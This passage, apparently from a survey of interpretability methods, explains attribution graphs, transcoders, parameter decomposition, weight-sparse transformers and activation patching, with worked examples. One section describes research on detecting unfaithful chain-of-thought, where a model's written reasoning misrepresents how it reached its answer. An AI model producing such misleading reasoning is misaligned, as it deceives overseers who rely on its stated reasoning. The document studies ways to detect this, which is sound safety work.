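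3. Subtract the predicted MLP outputs from the real ones, and add the differences to the graph as *error nodes*. These represent everything the transcoder missed.
4. Fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
5. Calculate an edge from each earlier node to each later one by multiplying the source's activation by the effective weight between them.
6. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
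7. Read examples of text that activate the remaining features, label them, and group those with similar roles.

The effective weight adds up every direct route from the source to the target, either along the residual stream or through attention heads that copy information to another position. It excludes routes through other features, because those features have their own edges.

The error nodes make the corrected substitute's output match the model's exactly on this prompt. Holding attention and rescaling fixed makes the direct connections linear, so a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges plus constant offsets. The first section's example with four neurons used the same kind of sum, but here it also applies to features in the middle of the network.

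The table shows made-up numbers for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature "say Austin" makes the model more likely to write "Austin".

| Edge | Source activation | Effective weight | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Other features → "Texas" | – | – | 0.6 |
| Error nodes → "Texas" | – | – | 0.4 |
| "Texas" → "say Austin" | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
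| "say a capital" → "say Austin" | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| "Dallas" → "say Austin" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Error nodes → "say Austin" | – | – | −0.2 |

The edges into "Texas" add up to 3.0, as do the edges into "say Austin". According to the graph, removing "Dallas" would lower the input of "say Austin" by 0.4 directly and by another 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 through "Texas", leaving 1.4.

The real effect could be larger, because features in Anthropic's transcoder stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. If the threshold for "Texas" were 1.5, removing "Dallas" would turn "Texas" off instead of lowering it to 1.0, and the input to "say Austin" would fall to 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function closely near one point but can diverge from it further away.

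A ten-token prompt would have about 1,000 active features, and even short prompts can produce millions of edges. With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while lowering the share of the behaviour explained by only 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers draw the simple diagrams in published papers only after choosing which features to group and what to call them.

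### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group both lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route doesn't account for the whole answer.

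To check the graph, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the original model and measured the effects:

- Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital". The model answered with other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas".
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

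They chose the labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't fit the groups to the results. But they suppressed features by setting each one's activation to a negative multiple of its original value, which is a stronger change than removing the feature.

Lindsey and colleagues regard the model's output as the most important check, because changes in the other features are weaker evidence. During an intervention, they hold activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer agree with the graph's direct edges.

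In a further test, they took the "California" features from the same question about Oakland, suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt, and activated "California" in its place. The model answered "Sacramento". General disruption could easily have stopped the model from saying "Austin", but it is unlikely to have produced the capital of the inserted state. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the inserted features represented something other than a US state.

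The swap is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to find the capital. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the two-step route rather than the shortcut, because a strong intervention on one route can override the other.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the end of the line, and only then choose a word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning.

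But the graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features at the word "it" represented the rhyming sound and activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Those features then made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the second line. Attention heads can copy information directly from an earlier position, so the plan didn't have to pass through the words in between.

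The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time and measured how the probability of the final word changed. It changed only when they intervened at the line break, the one place where the planning features were active.

A display of current activations would be misleading here. In the grid described earlier, someone who looked only at the column that predicts "rabbit" would see the features that produce the word but miss the plan several columns to the left.

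Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism can occur, and warn that their selection is biased towards cases their tools can handle. The experiment therefore shows that the model planned in particular poems, but not how often it plans.

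Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it, but they can apply the method to other models with a library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for the graphs, and researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since published replications and extensions there.

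### What fixed attention leaves out

Fixing the attention patterns simplifies the calculations but removes part of the explanation. The graph shows the information a head copied from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the token it copied from.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which their 18-layer model completes an acronym. After "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it writes "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to its initial, but "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly because it affects where the attention heads attend, an effect the graph can't show.

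In some prompts, the most important step could happen inside the attention pattern. Suppose a text says that Ann has the key and Bob has the map, then asks who has the key. The graph might show a head copying "Ann" to the final position, followed by a feature that promotes "Ann". But the step of selecting Ann over Bob would have happened inside the attention pattern.

### Comparing predicted and actual effects

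A transcoder can also predict an MLP layer's output correctly from the wrong input. Suppose the layer responds to "Texas", but "Dallas" and "Texas" were nearly always active together in the transcoder's training data. A transcoder feature that responds to "Dallas" would then predict the layer's output just as well. The graph would show an edge from "Dallas" and omit "Texas". Only a test that changed one without changing the other would reveal the mistake.

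In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran many such tests on image generators. A model like FLUX.1[schnell] starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of four steps, guided by a text prompt. It represents image patches and words as separate sets of vectors, which attention connects. Each graph explains a single feature, such as a patch of red, in one place at one step.

For each graph, the researchers took the 30 features that most influenced other features. They removed each one from the original model and measured the change in the inputs of the other 29, giving 870 pairs. They then compared these changes with the graph's predictions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and averages 0 for random orders.

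| Model | Time per graph | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 40 minutes (median, one H100) | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 40 minutes (median, one H100) | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image features | 46 minutes (average, one A100) | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 23 minutes (average, one A100) | 0.57 |

The H100 and A100 are Nvidia data-centre chips. For comparison, Mazur and colleagues cite an average of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found for a language model in a similar but not identical test.

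These correlations are well above chance but allow many errors. With only four effects, a graph that separated the two largest from the two smallest but reversed the order within each group would score 0.6. Among the less influential pairs in FLUX.1[schnell], effects with similar predictions could differ tenfold or more.

The test also uses the absolute sizes of the effects, so a graph could score well even if it showed a feature being raised when it was actually lowered. All 30 features come from the graph, so the test can't detect an important feature that the graph omits. It would be useful to compare the graph with a simpler prediction based only on each feature's activation and layer, since nearby or strongly active features may have larger effects in general.

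The error nodes give a rough idea of how much is missing. Mazur and colleagues calculated how much of each target feature's input came from different kinds of node in the final graphs for FLUX.1[schnell]. For text features, other features supplied 84% on average and error nodes about 4%. For image features, the figures were 46% and 30%. Most of the rest came directly from the model's input or from parts that the thresholds and pruning had removed. The graph of an image feature may therefore explain only about half of its activity.

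### Choosing features by connections or activations

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph is more useful than a list of active features. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1[schnell] often draws a red one. The graph for the model's "red" feature showed that words for the object were increasing its activation, while the requested colour was decreasing it.

The researchers suppressed the "red" feature together with three others and compared several ways of choosing those three. They generated 240 images in each case, and one person judged them without knowing which method had produced each image.

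| How the three other features were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No features suppressed | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Only the "red" feature suppressed | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Much more active than on a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

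Features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than the most active features did, but they also destroyed the object more often. The fairest comparison is with features that tend to be active together with "red". The graph's features produced the requested colour about five percentage points more often than those did, which wasn't a statistically significant difference, but they destroyed fewer objects.

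The graph had a clearer advantage in FLUX.1[dev]. Features taken from the graph produced the requested colour in 81.9% of images that would otherwise have been red, compared with 62.7% for the features active together with "red". They also destroyed far fewer objects (7.2% compared with 31.3%). A vision-language model judged these images, and it had agreed with the human judge on most of the earlier ones. So activation patterns can be a good guide to which features matter, but the connections add useful information.

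The connections can also reveal effects with the opposite sign to what a label suggests. Mazur and colleagues found a feature that was active on the word "dog", but its edges mostly lowered features for cats. An activation display would probably label it "dog". They ran three tests on prompts that asked for a dog:

- Reversing this feature's effect never produced a cat in 36 images.
- Suppressing the main dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one.
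- Doing both, with weaker changes, turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of the images.

The combined test used different strengths from the others, so it doesn't cleanly isolate the suppressing feature's contribution. But it supports the graph, in which the model both represents the dog and suppresses the alternative.

Graphs can also show when a feature matters. In FLUX.1[schnell], the text side accounted for 89.9% of the influence on image features at the first step but only 5.4% at the fourth. This suggests that changing text features late should have little effect. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of the images when done during the first two steps and from none when done during the last two.

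### Computing and labelling a graph

MAV can update its display as a model writes, but attribution graphs take much longer to produce. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, answers questions about images. A graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. At that rate, tracing every token of a 300-token answer would take 100 hours.

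The other steps took longer. Training the transcoders used eight H100s for about 60 hours, though this is only done once for each model. Collecting examples of what activated about 1,000 features in one graph took 20 H100-hours, or 60 times as long as calculating the graph. People then had to label and group the features by hand.

In one case, Gemma answered "five" when asked about a hand with six fingers. The graph showed features for hands strongly promoting "five", while features for "six" stayed weak. A plausible explanation is that the model's general association between hands and five outweighs its ability to count. But Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of the MLP layers, so those tests show only that the features affect that version. Similar tests on the original model would be stronger evidence.

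Language models can help with the labelling. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses one to write four or five variations on a prompt, keeping its structure but changing the people, places or things. If a feature from the Dallas prompt is also active when the question is about Oakland, "Dallas" is probably the wrong label. *ADAG* (2026) groups units by what influences them and what they influence, then has a language model write the descriptions. Its test case is the same type of question about capitals. Researchers already understand these questions unusually well, so the method may do worse on prompts without a known answer.

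### Several prompts and longer answers

An attribution graph describes one prediction for one prompt. A feature that has no effect on that prediction may be essential to another, and an edge may disappear when attention changes. To get a more general picture, researchers can compare many graphs or study the transcoder's weights, which apply to every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried using the weights and found that the connections were often harder to interpret than graphs, because they include many interactions that don't matter in practice. Still, these connections helped them understand how a model adds small numbers.

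Comparing prompts can reveal some general patterns. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This resembles the finding described earlier that newer models share a larger proportion of their neurons across languages.

A model may write out its reasoning before answering, but the text may not reflect how it reached the answer. Researchers call such reasoning *unfaithful*. Comparing the text with a graph could help detect this, but tracing every token in a long answer would take too long. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore trace only a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed.

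Shen and colleagues convert each sentence's graph into a short list of numbers and connect the sentences into a larger graph of the internal reasoning. They then build a second graph of the written reasoning and measure how much the two differ, treating a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness. They report that this method detected unfaithful reasoning better than existing methods on four datasets. They also cite earlier work that used the shape of attribution graphs to predict whether individual reasoning steps were correct, though only for short texts.

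The graphs seem to contain information about both correctness and faithfulness, which are separate properties because a model can reach the right answer by a method that its written reasoning doesn't describe. It is unclear exactly what the difference score measures. The graph for the written reasoning comes from the model's activations, averaged over each sentence, so the method compares two summaries of the network's activity. The datasets also label reasoning as unfaithful based on observable signs, not on direct knowledge of how the model reached its answer.

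Testing the score on faithful and unfaithful answers of similar length and difficulty would help rule out simpler explanations. For example, harder questions might produce both more complicated graphs and less faithful reasoning, even if nothing in the graph is specific to the mismatch.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

Many of these problems come from the transcoder, which circuit tracing might avoid by using the model's own neurons as nodes. Researchers then wouldn't have to train a transcoder, and the graph would need no error nodes for the parts of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to predict. There would also be no risk that the transcoder used a different method from the layer it replaced.

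The main objection to tracing through neurons is that they may be too numerous and too hard to interpret. A transcoder might have about a hundred active features at each token position, while nearly every neuron in a SwiGLU model has a non-zero activation. Tracing through neurons is practical only if a small number of them account for most of the effect on a particular answer. Accurate labels for each neuron's role would also help. The objection is weaker if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function.

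There is some evidence that neurons are good enough, at least for simple questions. *ADAG* reports that Arora and colleagues (2026) found a very similar two-step route in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in which the model first recalls which state a city is in and then that state's capital. When *ADAG* automatically grouped the units for these questions, one group was labeled "Dallas Texas", and the display includes descriptions of the neurons in that group.

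A graph built from neurons still has the other limitations. If it holds attention patterns fixed, it can't show why a head attended to one word instead of another. In a SwiGLU model, a neuron's gate and "up" values both depend on earlier neurons, so dividing the credit among those neurons requires an approximation. Even without reconstruction errors, the graph can still be poor at predicting the effects of large changes.

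Ameisen and colleagues say that neurons or ordinary transcoders can replace cross-layer transcoders in their method and still give useful results. They prefer cross-layer transcoders because they found the resulting circuits simpler and easier to interpret, and they think this justifies the extra resources required. A fair comparison would use the same prompts and number of nodes for each method, then measure how well the graphs predict the effects of removing those nodes from the original model.

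## Showing which weights are in use

A dense model uses nearly all of its weights for every token, so adding them to an activation display would not by itself show which ones matter.

Researchers have tried two ways around this. One splits a trained model's weights into parts, only a few of which matter for any given token. The other trains a model in which most weights are zero, leaving fewer connections to follow. Both have given readable results, but only in models far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

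### Why single weights are poor units

Take a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). For the input (1, 1), the output is (2 + 1, 1 + 2) = (3, 3), and all four weights take part. But W is also the sum of two simpler matrices:

- Part A has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5).
- Part B has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

| Input | Output of part A | Output of part B | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
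| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (2, 1) |

Each part is a *rank-one* matrix, so it responds to one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output. Part A responds to the sum of the two inputs and part B to their difference. All four weights in W are active on both (1, 1) and (1, −1), but part B outputs zero on the first input and part A outputs zero on the second.

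Testing the weights one at a time would hide this. Setting the top right weight to zero changes the first output from (3, 3) to (2, 3) and the second from (1, −1) to (2, −1), so the weight looks necessary for both. The other three weights would look necessary too.

W can be split in many ways, and most are less helpful. Putting each row in its own part also gives two rank-one matrices, but both contribute to the output for (1, 1). A useful method therefore has to look for a split that uses as few parts as possible on each input.

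### Splitting a language model's weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this for a whole language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder.

Subcomponent 1 multiplies the input by v₁ to get a single number, then adds that multiple of u₁ to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

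A second neural network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale g from 0 to 1. To check these estimates, training runs the model with every subcomponent scaled by

g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. One with g = 0 may end up at full strength, at half strength or absent, and the model's output should stay nearly the same in every case. Training also penalises high importance, so it favours decompositions that need few subcomponents per token. A further penalty on subcomponents that matter for many tokens helps to break up any that do two unrelated jobs.

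The group's previous method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), chose r at random and worked mainly on toy models. VPD also uses an optimiser to search for the values of r that damage the output most, which is the "adversarial" part.

The search matters because removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together is a weak test. In the first section's example, neurons 3 and 4 cancel each other out, so they would look unimportant if they were only ever removed together. The adversary would remove only one of them, so VPD would count both as important.

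It also rules out decompositions that act as lookup tables, with a separate subcomponent for each training text that reproduces the right output for that text alone. Such a decomposition would pass the weak test without describing the model. It fails under VPD because the adversary can switch on the subcomponents for other texts and spoil the output.

### How much the important parts explain

The test model was a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices but left out the token vectors, which hold more than half of the weights. The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in regular use. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, had some importance for a given token.

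A display of these subcomponents would be about the same size as a display of the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, but it would also cover attention, and most of it would be dark. It would depend on the second network's estimates. The published settings imply that this network has more than 500 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it describes.

Keeping only the important subcomponents made the model noticeably worse:

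| Subcomponents kept | Loss (nats per token) | Share of training compute needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones in full, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row means the reduced model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. It typically gives the correct next token about 20% less probability than the finished model. So the other 98% of subcomponents still matter somewhat, at least in combination.

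A stronger adversary could do much more damage. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions (zero if they are identical) was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, and the predictions had nothing to do with the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but they argue that total robustness is the wrong goal, because thousands of idle circuits each add a little noise and an adversary with unlimited freedom could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, so there is no firm count of the subcomponents in use.

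VPD also lost less accuracy than transcoders, the substitutes for MLP layers used in circuit tracing, when each method replaced all four MLP layers at once with a given number of active units. This held whether the count was of units per matrix, units per MLP layer or weights inside the units. But VPD had been trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer separately. When the training goals were the same, VPD no longer led consistently, although it did better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training goal.

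VPD's clearer advantage is that its units depend less on a setting the researcher chooses. When VPD was given room for eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, much as larger sparse autoencoders split "the" into finer features.

### Attention that spans several heads

VPD also decomposes the attention matrices, so it can help explain why a head attended to one token and not another, which circuit tracing leaves unexplained when it holds attention patterns fixed. A head calculates its attention by matching a *query* from the current token against a *key* from each earlier one. VPD splits both into subcomponents, so the score is a sum over query-key pairs of subcomponents, and a display can show how much each pair added.

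In the model's second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent produce this behaviour in several heads at once, whereas earlier research would have called the one head a "previous token head" and treated it as the unit responsible. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent in that layer made no visible difference.

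Both subcomponents in this pair are important on more than 96% of tokens. This poses a difficulty for VPD, which tells parts apart by when the model uses them. A comment on the LessWrong post *Interpreting language model parameters* points out that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

Another query subcomponent is often active when it isn't necessary. It responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems" almost wherever they occur. But it is usually important only after words like "it" or "there", as in "there is", because otherwise it has no matching key. In "he was", it is active but barely necessary. The interactive version of the paper marks activation and importance separately.

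### From "princess" to "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this one prediction in two ways. The first simply searched for a small set that still predicted "her", with everything else removed. It needed six subcomponents, which formed two routes:

- One picks up that "princess" is female and carries this to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer.
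- The other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns that could follow it.

This explanation is incomplete, even though the model still predicts "her" with only these six subcomponents. It gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does, which means the explanation has left out whatever made other words more likely in the full model. When an adversary could restore some of the missing subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

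The second search required the set to withstand an adversary and kept 150 subcomponents, though the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. For "The prince lost", the same search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the "princess" graph. The simpler search again found six, and running the "princess" prompt with those six produced "his". The model may therefore treat male pronouns as the default unless something indicates otherwise.

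Six subcomponents are enough to produce the word when nothing else interferes, and about 150 are needed for a prediction that withstands interference, so neither number is simply the size of the circuit. A diagram of the six would be much easier to read, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that the rest of the model was idle. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the earlier research that found small circuits by removing everything else.

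They draw these results as attribution graphs whose edges are based on gradients, so the earlier warnings about gradients and saturation apply. They also acknowledge the more basic limit that nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph without the original model. An edge shows how strong an influence is but not the rule behind it, which depends on the nonlinear functions in between.

### Changing one part by hand

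If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should affect that job and little else. In the two-by-two example, changing what part B writes would alter all four weights and the output for (1, −1), but not the output for (1, 1).

Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and much less active on other colons. They kept its input direction and replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

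For comparison, they trained a LoRA, a small addition to the same matrix that learns the change from examples. With 10 examples, the LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The manual edit needed no training examples, so it could be useful where examples are scarce. But the researchers chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them, and describe the case as cherry-picked.

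*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned selected subcomponents of the same model. Training only the subcomponent whose description mentioned German and nothing else improved the results. This single exploratory case is some evidence that the descriptions help in choosing what to change.

### Training a model with few connections

VPD is used to interpret weights that training has already tangled together. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid much of the tangling by changing the training. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until as few as one weight in 1,000 remained.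 They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

The missing connections are the same for every input, unlike in a mixture-of-experts model, so a researcher can draw the remaining connections once and then see which carry a signal.

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that still performed well when they fixed every other unit at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

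One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position.
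3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model writes.

The parts of this circuit have 41 connections in total, so someone could plausibly trace it without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits are harder to trace. In one that counts nested brackets, the main parts have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

Even so, the bracket circuit led to a correct prediction. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. In a made-up example, two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one among 10. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake, closing long nested lists with one bracket too few, as did dense models of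 similar ability.

The bracket result suggests that sparse and dense models may solve some tasks the same way. For a more direct test, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write the other type of mark. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary, and two successful changes don't show that the dense model has the same nine connections.

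The small circuits also call for caution because they were tested by holding every other unit at its average, which is only one of many possible interventions. In VPD's "princess" example, that kind of test kept six subcomponents, while an adversarial one kept 150. Gao and colleagues also found that removing the circuit's own nodes badly damaged performance, but they accept that full confidence would need stricter tests.

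Weight-sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, but it needs more computing power. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

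### Can anyone describe a single weight?

With so few weights left, each one might have an identifiable purpose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on MLP weights in four small models. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. One rule was that the token is "import" or "from".

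They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens. The table shows the share of non-zero weights whose rules passed on the text used to write them, and the share whose rules passed reliably on ten new samples.

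| Model | Original text | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and training data. Testing on new samples is essential because about one weight in eight in Pythia-70m seemed to have a clear role, but almost none of those roles held up. Labelling individual weights in an ordinary dense model would therefore mostly produce labels that fit by coincidence.

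Most non-zero weights in the sparse models also failed. Some may have a purpose that the rules couldn't express, since the rules covered only a token and its neighbours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a successful rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

### The largest models so far

As of October 2026, the 67-million-weight model appears to be the largest language model that anyone has fully decomposed with VPD or a similar method. Llama-3-8B is about 120 times larger. For weight-sparse training, Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their models have many more weights if zeros are included.

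In a post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the developers of VPD describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The published results don't yet test that claim. Decomposing a larger model would require a good enough importance network and adversary for that model, and the paper lists both as things to improve. It also suggests decomposing a model only for a chosen kind of text, which might take less compute.

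Gao and colleagues similarly propose training a sparse model, with bridges to a frontier model, on a single important type of behaviour, such as deception. They would also like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for the same circuits in dense models.

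## Checking the picture by intervening in the network

The displays of neurons, features, experts and weights described so far all suggest that some parts of a network matter more than others. Researchers test this by changing a part while the network runs and measuring how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presents such testing as the last of three steps, after splitting the network into components and describing what each does.

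Intervention tests have shown that a network can do without some units that stand out in a display of its activations. But the result depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original activation, and networks often compensate for a missing part.

### Three ways to remove a part

Removing a component's contribution is called *ablation*. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the activation from a different text.

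Suppose a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and three units each add their activation to the score for "Paris". One unit is active on all text, one responds to landmarks, and one responds only to the Eiffel Tower. The numbers are made up:

| | Always active | Landmarks | Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on this prompt | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average activation | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation on "The Colosseum is in" | 5 | 4 | 0 |
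| Drop in score, zero ablation | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Drop in score, mean ablation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Drop in score, Colosseum activation | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Zero ablation ranks the units in the same order as their brightness and puts the least informative one first. Mean ablation finds the units that distinguish this prompt from average text. Substituting activations from the Colosseum prompt finds only the unit that distinguishes one landmark from the other. All three results are correct, but each method measures a different kind of importance.

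The same thing happens in real models. A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation for those who take that mechanism for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name.

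Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing units' activations with their average (mean ablation) did significantly more damage to an image classifier than replacing them with zero. A possible reason is that the network used ReLU, so zero was a common activation, while the average may have been a value that the unit seldom took.

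### Patching between two prompts

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one prompt into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
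3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

Let D be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

If D is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.5. Patching the component restored half of the difference in D between the two prompts. An effect of 0 would mean the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean result.

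This direction, called *denoising*, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* copies the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and tests whether the original activation is necessary. Suppose this lowers D only from 6 to 5. That drop is a tenth of the difference in D between the two runs, even though denoising the same component restored half of it.

Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains such mismatches by comparing circuits to logic gates. If either of two heads can supply "Paris", restoring one is enough, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. Testing in only one direction can therefore miss components that testing in the other would find.

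The choice of prompts determines what the test can detect. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds components that distinguish the landmarks, while translating the prompt into Italian finds components that represent the language. Neither test would find a component that responds the same way to both prompts, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

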